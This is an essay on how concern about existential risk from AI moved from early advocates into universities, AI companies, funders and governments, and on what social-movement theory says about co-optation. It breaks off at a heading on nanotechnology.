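# What happens to a risk concern when it moves from advocates to universities, AI companies and government

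## How did worry about AI catastrophe reach universities, companies and governments?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. In 2000, only a small circle of people worried about it, and they wrote to each other on internet mailing lists. Today the largest AI companies employ staff to work on it, universities teach courses about it, and several governments run institutes that test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

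Two organisations that raised the concern early disagree about whether its spread has been a success. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, noted with some pride in its farewell statement that leading AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation in Berkeley, regards the same years as a defeat. "Our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency," MIRI writes, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone works out how to make it safe. MIRI's complaint is about the danger itself, and not about whether the concern changed as universities, companies and governments took it up. Sociologists have long asked that second question about other causes.

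Some of their terms are useful here. A social movement is a group of people and organisations acting together, at least partly outside established channels, to change something that others defend. A frame is a way of describing a problem that implies what is wrong, who should act and what they should do. Institutionalisation is the process by which a concern gains permanent jobs, budgets, procedures and recognised experts. Co-optation happens when an institution takes in a movement's people or language without granting its main demands. The last two can be hard to distinguish from outside, since a company that opens a safety department may or may not do anything the movement asked for.

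AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though people inside and outside it disagree about what it covers. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Companies have commercial reasons to want this, because customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask, so a researcher can spend a career on alignment without thinking about extinction. Growth in the field is therefore weak evidence that worry about AI catastrophe has grown.

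What a concern gains or loses as it moves into institutions depends on what we compare. One thing to compare is how the problem is framed, because the framing affects who should act and what they should do. Framing the danger from AI as an unsolved problem in computer science calls for computer scientists to act, with money for their research, while framing it as companies racing to build something they cannot control calls for legislators to pass a law.

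Another is independence, the ability to reach and publish unwelcome conclusions without losing income, access or position. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, did not have it. Google asked her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models and then pushed her to resign, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. (Gebru is a sharp critic of the worry about extinction, but the test is the same for its supporters.)

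The last is agenda-setting power, which is influence over the questions people study, discuss or decide, rather than the answers. Even if it never reads a draft, a foundation has this power when it funds research on how to make AI models obey but none on whether anyone should build them.

### From mailing lists to Oxford

The mailing list SL4 carried its first message in February 2000. It covered superintelligent AI, existential risks and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically alter the human condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, which later became MIRI, originally aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

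According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that somebody would have to align a superintelligent machine with human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. Campos and Schiff date this change to 2005. The earlier date looks more likely, because Yudkowsky had already published a long document on how to design a "friendly" AI in 2001. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) traces the later literature's division of superintelligences into friendly and hostile ones to that document. At this stage the institute still hoped to develop a friendly machine itself.

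The institute's influence in those years came mostly from writing and talking to people. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that would become the field's main funder, later described the institute's work before 2013 as writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference the institute started in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI grew into the community website LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to mathematical research.

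The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, mainly with a donation from the entrepreneur James Martin, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports. (Campos and Schiff wrongly give 2003.) Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with the concept of existential risk, though Bostrom had already defined the term in a 2002 article. The institute gave academic standing to ideas that Bostrom and his colleagues largely shared with Yudkowsky's circle after years of discussion on the mailing lists. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with AI as a main topic.

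Being part of a university did not protect the Future of Humanity Institute from closure. From 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, attributes the closure to bureaucratic obstacles, though he calls his account an epitaph and admits it is partial. There is no sign that the faculty was punishing the institute for a conclusion it disliked. Still, the decision that ended the institute was made by people with other priorities, and outside money could not save it once the faculty had barred it from fundraising.

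### Investors, a book and two companies

The worry reached companies at about the same time as universities, through a handful of personal contacts. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Campos and Schiff write that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with the connection. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party in Thiel's house he opened with a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to a proper meeting the next day. Thiel later invested about 2.25 million dollars, according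 to Business Insider. Tallinn's investment fund invested later and eventually owned about one per cent of the company, as he wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

The man who was warning about superintelligence helped finance one of the first companies that set out to build it, and a founder of the Cambridge centre owned part of that company. Nobody at the time seems to have seen a contradiction, because if someone was going to build superintelligence anyway, it was better for that person to have heard the arguments about its dangers.

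Worry about AI catastrophe reached the wider public in 2014. In April the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek signed an article on the subject with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. In July Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which explained how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control, and it became a bestseller. In October Elon Musk said that AI was probably the biggest existential threat.

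The book persuaded some rich people, but most AI researchers were still unconvinced or had ignored it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded in 2014, set out to change that. In January 2015 it held an invitation-only conference in Puerto Rico that brought together people who feared advanced AI and the academics and company researchers who were building it. A long list of AI experts then signed an open letter calling research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, and Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars to pay for such research. The letter probably owed much of its success to its mildness, since it asked for more research and AI researchers could sign it without criticising their own work. Pueyo records a less generous interpretation of Musk's money, as an attempt to head off a public backlash that might have hurt the industry, though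 such motives are hard to prove or disprove.

At the end of 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would build general AI for the benefit of everyone. According to Hagey, Thiel and Altman had been discussing DeepMind's progress, and OpenAI was partly a response to it. Musk, Altman, Thiel and several other backers jointly pledged $1 billion, which Campos and Schiff inaccurately describe as Musk "donating $1 billion" alongside other donors. The money had been promised, not yet paid, but it was still far more than philanthropists had previously spent on AI risk.

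OpenAI also employed a new kind of safety researcher. MIRI and the Oxford institute had held that aligning a superintelligence was extremely hard and that the decisive jump in ability might come suddenly. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team at some point, expected slower progress and thought the technical problems more tractable. Campos and Schiff treat this difference as central to the whole story, probably rightly. Experiments on today's systems are of little use if the danger comes in one leap, and a theorist is then as well placed as anyone to work on the problem. But if the danger comes gradually, researchers can learn from each generation of AI, and the best place to work is wherever the newest models are. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, turned the worry into a programme of experiments that ordinary machine-learning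 researchers could run.

### Open Philanthropy and the campuses

The third person Campos and Schiff associate with this outlook is Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good with money and careers. Karnofsky made AI risk a priority in 2016. Campos and Schiff say the foundation had granted about 330 million dollars to the field by 2023. A Washington Post report from July 2023, republished by the Anchorage Daily News, put the total at nearly half a billion, including money for think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and scholarships. The higher figure may reflect a wider definition of the field, but the total can safely be given only as several hundred million dollars.

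According to the same report, Karnofsky planned to build a pipeline of young people who would join the leading companies and press for change from inside. Stanford is one example of how this worked. In 2018 Paul Edwards, a historian of nuclear war and climate science, and the epidemiologist Steve Luby began teaching a freshman class there on preventing human extinction. They expected students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about rogue AI. Open Philanthropy gave the two men more than $1.5 million for a Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy also created a fellowship that paid student organisers up to $80,000 a year, and in about eighteen months AI safety groups appeared on some twenty campuses in the United States and Europe.

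These groups operated at universities but were not fully part of them. When the student Gabriel Mukobi started Stanford's in 2022, he wrote that it would recruit students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Members read each other's work on online forums, where comments took the place of peer review. Edwards found the writing very readable but was uneasy that "the academic world is being cut out". Within about a year, the subject began moving from the student club into the ordinary curriculum. By the summer of 2023, Stanford's computer science department was planning a course on alignment taught by a postdoctoral fellow, and Edwards stressed that it would be a regular Stanford class.

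Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant was 30 million dollars to OpenAI, and people in the field still argue about whether it was a mistake. Critics say the money helped the company succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly earlier or from other donors, and that the grant may have given the foundation some influence over how seriously the company took safety. Records can't settle the dispute because it depends on what would have happened without the grant.

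In 2021 Amodei, who is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, a rival whose declared purpose was safety. Christiano also left and started the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that later incubated an organisation for testing companies' models. By then the concern had a foundation behind it, a supply of graduates, and at least three companies whose leaders said they shared it, but it had almost no public following.

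### 2023: open letters and state institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians and newspapers were discussing what had been a specialist subject. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it, and so did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, another of those founders, resigned from Google and said he was worried about where the technology was going. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

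The companies did not take the specific action that the March letter demanded, but the heads of the leading AI companies joined hundreds of professors in signing the May statement, which made no specific demand. The statement made news around the world in large part because those company heads signed it. By signing, they publicly accepted the advocates' description of the danger without accepting any obligation to stop building the technology.

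Governments responded quickly. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own institute inside its standards agency, NIST. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Campos and Schiff also see the older organisations' influence in the vocabulary, because "alignment" and other terms that MIRI and the Oxford institute had promoted were by then common among researchers and had begun to reach policy.

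### Was it an elite project?

Worry about AI catastrophe spread through donors, founders, professors and officials, and hardly at all through the public. Campos and Schiff see this as the main difference between the concern about AI and the movements over climate change and animal welfare. (Campos also founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, so this is in part an insider's criticism.) Their explanation starts with the way advocates presented AI risk as a technical problem for researchers, even though they believed it threatened everyone. People who worry about farm animals can eat less meat or join a protest, but people who hear that AI risk is an open question in computer science can't do anything about it unless they are computer scientists.

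Campos and Schiff think this harmed the movement. It depended on a few wealthy donors, so it suffered when one of them, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, fell in a fraud scandal in 2022. It had no members to call their representatives or walk out of work. Its people also moved in the same social circles as people at the companies it was supposed to restrain, which may have made its organisations reluctant to fund anything too hostile to those companies. Campos and Schiff contrast the AI movement, which talked with companies but had no threat to back up the talks, with Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner of the late twentieth century who had very little money. Spira threatened companies such as Revlon with damaging advertisements while talking patiently with their employees, until the companies made the changes he wanted.

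People worried about AI catastrophe also got on badly with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, even though both groups wanted outside audits and stronger regulation. Many of the ethics researchers thought the talk of extinction was unscientific and a distraction, and resented the money and attention it drew. "The conversation is just hijacked," Timnit Gebru said in a Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News carried. Some on the safety side replied that a risk to the whole species matters far more than other harms, which probably made relations worse.

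Pueyo, an ecologist who wants economies to stop growing, had reached a similar view some years earlier. He called the early efforts technocratic, meaning that experts kept the matter within their own circles. His best evidence is a panel of leading AI researchers that met in 2008 and 2009 to consider the long-term future of their field. The panel's record includes a passage urging AI researchers to take the lead on the moral and legal issues "and not leave it to others!" Pueyo has a political programme, and he counts almost every initiative as technocratic, including Musk's donation and a letter against autonomous weapons that thousands of researchers signed. But his chronology supports the basic point, since it lists institutes, books, summits and gifts but no protests.

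The contrast with climate change is weaker than it looks, though. Scientists discussed global warming among themselves for decades before crowds marched about it, so an elite beginning may be normal for a danger that only specialists can see coming. Before ChatGPT, there was also little to show the public. A mass movement in 2010 would have been hard to organise against machines that did not exist and that most AI researchers thought were far off. The movement's small size after 2023, when the public had started paying attention, does need explaining. Habit and the movement's sources of money are plausible reasons, and both are consequences of its route through elite circles.

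### The size of the field

The AI safety field is hard to count because people disagree about what it includes. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes this problem recurring during the several weeks its author spent that spring compiling a census for the training programme MATS. Some people held positions at four organisations at once. One charity for young researchers spent perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort on AI and the rest on areas such as climate and global health. Another group collected cases of people whose mental health had suffered from talking to chatbots, which the author had never thought of as AI safety.

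A rough tally from organisations' websites gives about 1,100 full-time posts in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 2025 posts were technical. The tally almost certainly misses university researchers who do relevant work without using the label, and its company figures are very conservative, with only about 25 posts for OpenAI.

Funding has grown faster than staff. The grants listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025 add up to roughly 550 million dollars, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 400 million of that, more than Campos and Schiff record for the whole period up to 2023. The bulletin's estimates for 2026, many of them guesses based on public statements, add up to about 1.8 billion dollars.

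Only a small share of staff at AI companies work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, eight times the number in the 2025 tally, but the increase is more likely due to a different definition than to a hiring spree. xAI, Musk's AI company, had two or three.

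## What does movement sociology predict when outsiders are let in?

A count of safety staff can't show whether hiring them changed what a company does. Sociologists have studied outsiders entering institutions since before the First World War, mostly in trade unions, farmers' groups and civil rights campaigns. They have several models of what then happens to a cause's framing, independence and power to set agendas.

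The models fit AI imperfectly, starting with the definition of a movement. Amenta (2010) defines political social movements as groups that try to change society through the state "by mobilizing regular citizens for sustained political action". The definition covers lobbying and lawsuits as well as marches, so a group still counts after it opens an office in Washington. But before 2023 the people who worried about AI catastrophe mobilised hardly any regular citizens. They were a small circle of writers, donors and researchers, which is a movement only in a looser sense, so models based on mass movements may predict their course wrongly.

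### Selznick and Michels

The sociological idea of co-optation comes largely from Philip Selznick, who studied the Tennessee Valley Authority in the early 1940s. Congress had created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve the land in a poor part of the American South, and its directors promised to work through local people instead of giving orders from Washington. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick described co-optation as an organisation bringing new people into its leadership or policy-making so that they won't threaten it.

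Formal co-optation, as he called it, happened in public. County associations of farmers helped the Authority to distribute and test its fertiliser, which gave them some of the work and responsibility but very little say in policy. Informal co-optation was quieter and changed the Authority much more. The directors needed peace with the region's agricultural colleges and with the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers, so they let these groups run the farm programme. Under the influence of the colleges and their allies, the Authority gave up a plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs and sided against a federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers.

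Selznick's study suggests that an institution gives seats to people whose approval it wants and power to people who could seriously damage it. In AI, this would mean that companies invite advocates onto advisory councils and borrow their language, while investors, large customers and governments shape the decisions. The advocates would then share responsibility for choices they didn't make. In the 2010s, however, advocates had money and trained researchers when AI companies were short of both. Selznick's account implies that their influence was greatest then and shrank as the companies found money and researchers elsewhere.

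Markus Holdo (2019) objects that an institution can include its critics and still leave them free to criticise it, which he calls "non-cooptation". The institution may have selfish reasons for this, because only a critic known to be independent can lend it credibility. Lyndon Johnson worked with Martin Luther King on voting rights in 1965 while King's marches in Selma continued, and two years later King denounced Johnson's war in Vietnam. An AI company that wants the public to believe its safety tests has a similar reason to let outside testers publish bad results. But if journalists and officials can't tell which testers are independent, the company gains no credibility by tolerating independence.

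Robert Michels had reached a gloomier conclusion in 1911, that organisations drift from their founding goals even without the influence of outside institutions. In *Political Parties* he asked why the German Social Democrats, who believed in democracy more firmly than almost any other large organisation of their time, had a small and nearly permanent set of leaders. A big party needs full-time officials, he argued. The officials acquire skills that ordinary members lack, they control the party's newspapers and funds, and few of them want to go back to the factory. In time they avoid anything that might endanger the organisation, including pursuing the goals for which its members founded it. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes one exception, an American printers' union in which two organised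 parties regularly replaced each other in office through elections.

Michels argued that as an organisation ages, it softens its demands and a few people come to control its agenda. A few people do set the agenda in AI safety organisations, but his explanation doesn't apply, because most of these organisations never had a mass membership that could lose control. Their demands, however, have not uniformly softened. MIRI was founded to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and now wants everyone to stop building it. It is only one organisation, but it is among the oldest in the field, so oligarchy has had plenty of time to make it cautious.

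### Gamson's 53 groups

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. The two answers combine into four possible outcomes. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) lists them as full response, pre-emption, co-optation and collapse. The counts below are approximate.

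| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response (about 20 groups) | Co-optation (about 5) |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption (about 6) | Collapse (about 22) |

According to Fuller, 26 of the groups (49 per cent) won most or all of the new advantages. Co-optation in Gamson's strict sense, in which a group gains acceptance but no new advantages, was rare. Of the roughly 25 groups that gained acceptance, about four in five also gained something for their people.

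That should make us slower to assume that AI companies have bought off the safety researchers they hire, but it is not strong evidence. Critics whom Giugni reviews pointed out that trade unions made up a large part of the sample, and employer recognition is much of what a union fights for. The table also can't show cause and effect, since opponents may recognise a group because it has already beaten them.

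Gamson's question about advantages is also very hard to apply to AI. A union's members can check their wages. AI safety advocates claim to speak for everyone alive and for future generations, and the advantage these people would gain is that a disaster doesn't happen. Acceptance is easier to see. Company heads have signed a statement on extinction and governments have opened testing institutes, so the AI case belongs in the top row of the table, but nobody can yet say in which column. Many advocates would happily settle for pre-emption, in which companies made AI safe without recognizing the advocates.

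Steedly and Foley reanalysed Gamson's 53 cases in 1979 with better statistics and found that the strongest predictor of a group's success was that it did not aim to displace its opponents. Alliances, unity and limited, specific goals also helped, as did a willingness to use sanctions. Asking AI companies to test their models is a limited goal of this kind, while asking them to stop building the models is much closer to displacement. If AI is like Gamson's cases, the people who are let in will mostly be those who asked for less to begin with. Their moderation once inside is then weak evidence of what the institution did to them, because it may have been the reason they were let in.

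Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis of the same data was more damaging. As *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) recounts, Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and that broad national crises mattered instead. Other reanalyses supported Gamson, so the question remains open. For AI, Goldstone's result suggests that the release of ChatGPT may have done more to give advocates access to government than two decades of institutes and conferences. The advocates' preparation could still have mattered, because it meant experts and ideas were available when officials suddenly wanted them. But it would be a mistake to credit the movement with everything that followed it.

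### How mediation went to court

Gamson recorded how each challenge ended. Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, studied how co-optation happens by following the US community mediation movement over about 25 years. The movement began in the late 1970s. Its advocates thought the courts were expensive, slow and unresponsive to neighbourhoods' needs, and they wanted local volunteers to help people settle disputes themselves. They also had political aims, including social justice and local control over how communities handle conflict.

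The model's four stages begin with the challenge and the institution's decision to engage with it. Judges had too many cases, and mediation offered a way to shed some of them. They had no similar reason to want neighbourhoods to become more powerful. So judges and mediation advocates could start to cooperate while hoping for different things, without either deceiving the other.

Next, the institution takes over the movement's language and techniques. Courts and lawyers start talking about mediation and practising it, and they ask experienced advocates for advice. The advocates have good reasons to give it, since they get cases, money and some respectability, and more people get to mediate instead of sue.

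In the third stage, people and programmes move inside the institutions. Courts employ mediators and run their own mediation schemes, while the community centres come to rely on cases that judges send them. A centre that gets most of its work from a court will naturally pay attention to what the court counts, such as how many cases settle and how fast, which is easier to measure than whether a neighbourhood has been empowered.

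In the last stage, the state makes rules for the practice and the movement has to respond. For example, a court that requires mediators to have professional credentials can shut out the neighbourhood volunteers the movement started with. Some centres adapt, others look for money elsewhere, and some advocates leave to start again outside.

All three yardsticks show a change in this case. The frame shifts from giving communities control to relieving the courts, centres lose independence as they come to need referrals, and judges gain influence over which disputes get mediated. But mediation also reached many people who would never have heard of it if it had stayed in a few neighbourhood centres. Advocates blamed lawyers as well as judges for the losses. Danesh and Danesh, in *Has Conflict Resolution Grown Up?*, report a "vehement strand of criticism" from within the wider field of conflict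 resolution that lawyers had taken the movement over. The process may not run in only one direction. Bush, in *Staying in Orbit, or Breaking Free*, counts four cycles in four decades of relations between mediation and the courts. Coy and Hedeen themselves write of degrees of co-optation, which allows for a movement that has lost some of its aims and kept others.

AI companies have a commercial reason to adopt alignment research, much as judges had a practical reason to adopt mediation, but they have no such reason to adopt a halt. The model would therefore predict that the half of the programme that is useful to companies will spread quickly under its original name. But the model assumes that the institution and the movement are separate, which fits courts because they existed long before community mediation. It fits some AI companies less well because their founders already shared the worry.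 Several of the movement's people founded Anthropic, so it is hard to say that the company absorbed them.

### Does coming inside end the protest?

Meyer and Laschever (2014), in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, find a similar sorting in American politics generally. They list the ways a movement enters government: its people take office, politicians absorb its ideas and often redefine them, legislatures pass laws, governments create agencies, and the movement's own organisations become professional lobbies. People willing to accept small steps come in, while those who refuse to compromise end up at the margins, cut off from officials and from their moderate allies. The movement gains a secure place but accepts what Meyer and Laschever call "a rough peace with restricted ambitions".

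Goldstone, who also challenged Gamson's results, argues in *More social movements or fewer?* (2004) that a movement can remain a movement after it enters an institution, contrary to what many scholars had assumed. His evidence is that protest and ordinary politics tend to rise together. American women kept protesting long after they won the vote, over issues including abortion and medical care. Among four eastern European countries that became democracies around 1990, Poland and East Germany had the most active political parties and also the most protest. Goldstone suspects that groups do best when they combine protest with lobbying and elections.

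On this view, safety researchers who take jobs in companies or government don't weaken the outside movement, and may even strengthen it. But Goldstone's cases are mostly about citizens and states, which limits how far they apply here. An employer can fire a researcher for joining a protest, whereas the government gained no such power over women when they won the vote.

Mary Fainsod Katzenstein's work is more useful here because she studied protest by people inside hierarchies. In *Faithful and Fearless* (1998), she compared feminists in the American armed forces with feminists in the Catholic Church and found that both groups kept protesting from within. Servicewomen could appeal to equal-opportunity law and to sympathetic members of Congress, so they pressed for specific reforms. Catholic women had no comparable legal hold on the Church, and they questioned its whole structure in writing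 and at meetings. The legal protection available to each group did much to shape the kind of protest it chose. For staff at AI companies, employment law and the terms of their contracts therefore matter as much as their convictions.

*The inner struggle* (Guevara Fino, 2025) reports that some scholars would rather drop the word "co-optation" because it judges activists by a standard of authenticity that has little to do with the activists' own experience of politics. Their objection is persuasive in the AI case. Paul Christiano already thought alignment more tractable than MIRI did when he led safety work at OpenAI, so it makes little sense to say that working there moved him away from MIRI's position. Calling him co-opted assumes that MIRI's demands are the movement's real ones.

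Guevara Fino keeps the word "co-optation" because activists themselves feel it as a moral matter. He proposes asking whether people are acting like the kind of person they want to be, which he calls moral authenticity. That is fairer to the individual, but it isn't a sufficient test, since someone whose opinions have slowly moved towards their employer's may feel perfectly authentic. Comparing people's views with what they themselves said before they took the job is also fair to them and reveals such changes, at least when they wrote their earlier views down.

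### A theory of movements inside science

AI safety is also an attempt to change what scientists work on, and Frickel and Gross (2005) model such attempts in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community. If nobody resists, the effort is ordinary research. Such movements are temporary, and one way they end is by succeeding, when their ideas become standard practice in the field.

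The theory consists of four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as jobs, money and prestige, and if it has places where its members can meet potential recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate departments. Its success also depends on how well its members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory, objects that these are conditions that help a movement, not a general theory, because Frickel and Gross say little about how the conditions worked in particular cases. The AI case can still be compared with these conditions.

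The idea that movements begin with complaints from high-status scholars fits the AI case worst. Yudkowsky had no university post, and Bostrom was a philosopher with no standing among computer scientists. Stuart Russell spoke up in 2014, and Hinton and Bengio did so in 2023, when the movement was more than twenty years old. Their support probably helped the movement succeed, but it can't explain why the movement arose. Hinton and Bengio's complaint was also unusual, because scholars who rebel against their field usually think its leading approach is mistaken. Hinton and Bengio had built the leading approach and were alarmed at how well it worked.

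The theory's account of resources fits AI safety better, but many AI safety jobs are at companies that make the product under study. Frickel and Gross mainly had universities in mind as employers, and a university loses no sales when its toxicologist finds that a chemical is dangerous. The theory correctly predicts that a movement with jobs to offer will grow, but we can infer much less from it about a movement whose opponent offers the jobs.

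The proposition about places to recruit fits most easily of the four. The Singularity Summit, LessWrong, the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and the campus groups all gave believers sustained contact with people who might join them. However, only the Puerto Rico conference let them meet many established AI researchers in person. A student could join through LessWrong or a campus club and spend years on the subject without having to persuade a sceptical professor. This made recruitment easier but probably slowed the movement's acceptance in computer science.

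The proposition about framing bears most directly on the framing yardstick. To win over a field, a movement has to describe its worry in terms that people in the field already care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did that for machine-learning researchers in 2016. Each success gives the movement a reason to talk more about what interests the new recruits and less about what put them off. This change is a loss if the movement drops ideas because they are embarrassing rather than because they have failed a test. But it may also make a vague fear precise, and experiments may show that some of the original fears were wrong.

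MIRI took an early interest in the theory. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel for MIRI and asked who might use such research. Frickel answered that academics who want to change the direction of their field might find it useful, because many of them hold the "largely mistaken" belief that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary but not sufficient, and ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances to defeat the opposition. He added that the theory was still under development as a recipe for collective action, and that case studies alone could not show how far it generalises.

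Frickel's main example was climate change. He said that people who denied it organised before climate scientists did and blocked serious policy in the United States, even though the scientists had the data. A movement can therefore win for a time while being wrong, so the spread of AI safety through universities and companies is not evidence that AI is dangerous, nor is the movement's skill at organising evidence against that.

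The movement's own recollections offer some support for Frickel's view. At a conference of effective altruists in 2018, the interviewer Rob Wiblin remarked that they had moved towards existential risk since 2012 without discovering many new arguments, according to the transcript of EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)* (2018). That looks like the effect of organisation and social influence, but new evidence could also explain the shift. In those six years neural networks became good at recognising images and beat the world's best Go players, so a reasonable person could have been unconvinced by an argument in 2012 and convinced by the same one in 2018.

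The theory covers only part of what AI safety advocates want. Frickel and Gross had in mind movements whose aims are modest by political standards, whose members mostly risk their reputations, and whose victories the public may never notice. A school of sociology succeeds when sociologists adopt it, but AI safety researchers could fill every computer science department and still fail if companies kept building systems that nobody could control.

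### Signs of co-optation and signs of success

The best place to start is with the demands advocates wrote down before they joined these institutions. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, an article on how to study what movements achieve, cites the sociologist Claus Offe, who defines substantive success as a power elite making decisions that match the movement's demands. Anyone can check, for instance, whether companies paused as the March 2023 letter asked. Dropping a demand doesn't prove co-optation, because advocates may have learned something new. There is more reason to suspect it when people who took the institution's money change their minds and equally well-informed people who stayed outside do not.

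Decisions in which safety and profit conflict reveal more about the influence of safety staff than spending on safety does, because much of that spending also improves the product. A company concedes something to its safety staff when it holds back a profitable model because they object. A government does the same when it gives its testing institute the power to block a release. If years pass without any such decision, co-optation becomes the more likely explanation, unless the staff had nothing serious to object to.

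What insiders publish and what happens to them afterwards both indicate how independent they are. The number of critical reports is hard to interpret alone, because an institute that has never embarrassed its host may have found nothing embarrassing. It helps to know who could have stopped a report, whether anyone tried, and whether its writers still had their jobs a year later. Another sign is whether insiders keep working with outside critics. Meyer and Laschever would expect those ties to weaken, while Goldstone would expect people to keep working both inside institutions and with critics outside them.

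We can assess agenda-setting power by looking at who chooses the questions. Selznick's farmers could help decide how to carry out the fertiliser programme but not whether the Authority should have a different one. Safety researchers are in the same position if they can choose how to test a model but can't get anyone to discuss whether to build it. We can infer little from seats on a committee until we know whether the committee controls a budget or can delay a decision.

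Any of these gains may be temporary. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied welfare and protest by the poor, argued that governments make concessions during unrest and usually take them back when it subsides. Giugni reports that later studies of their thesis were inconclusive. Still, the possibility is a good reason to judge a safety commitment some time after media coverage has faded, and preferably after the commitment has become hard to keep.

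Even a lasting concession may have had little to do with the movement. Giugni's example is Shell, which gave up its plan to dispose of an old oil rig, the Brent Spar, in 1995 after Greenpeace organised a boycott and sales fell. He points out that someone else, such as a politician, may have persuaded the company. The same doubt applies to every safety measure that an AI company might have adopted anyway to please customers or avoid lawsuits. One way to reduce it is to compare companies that sell similar products but took in very different numbers of people from the movement. If they all adopt the same safeguards at about the same time, customers, regulators or the courts are a better explanation than the people from the movement.

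## What happened to earlier concerns, about nanotechnology and genetic engineering?

AI companies have employed safety researchers for only about ten years, so it is too early to say how this will turn out. The outcomes of two older concerns are clearer. In the 1960s, theologians warned that some biologists wanted to redesign the human race, and in the 1980s, a few American futurists warned that tiny self-copying machines might destroy life on Earth. Both concerns reached Congress. The futurists eventually lost nearly all influence over nanotechnology, which they had made famous. The dispute over genetic engineering helped to produce a new profession, bioethics, which now has a place in almost every American hospital.

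### How scientists adopted nanotechnology

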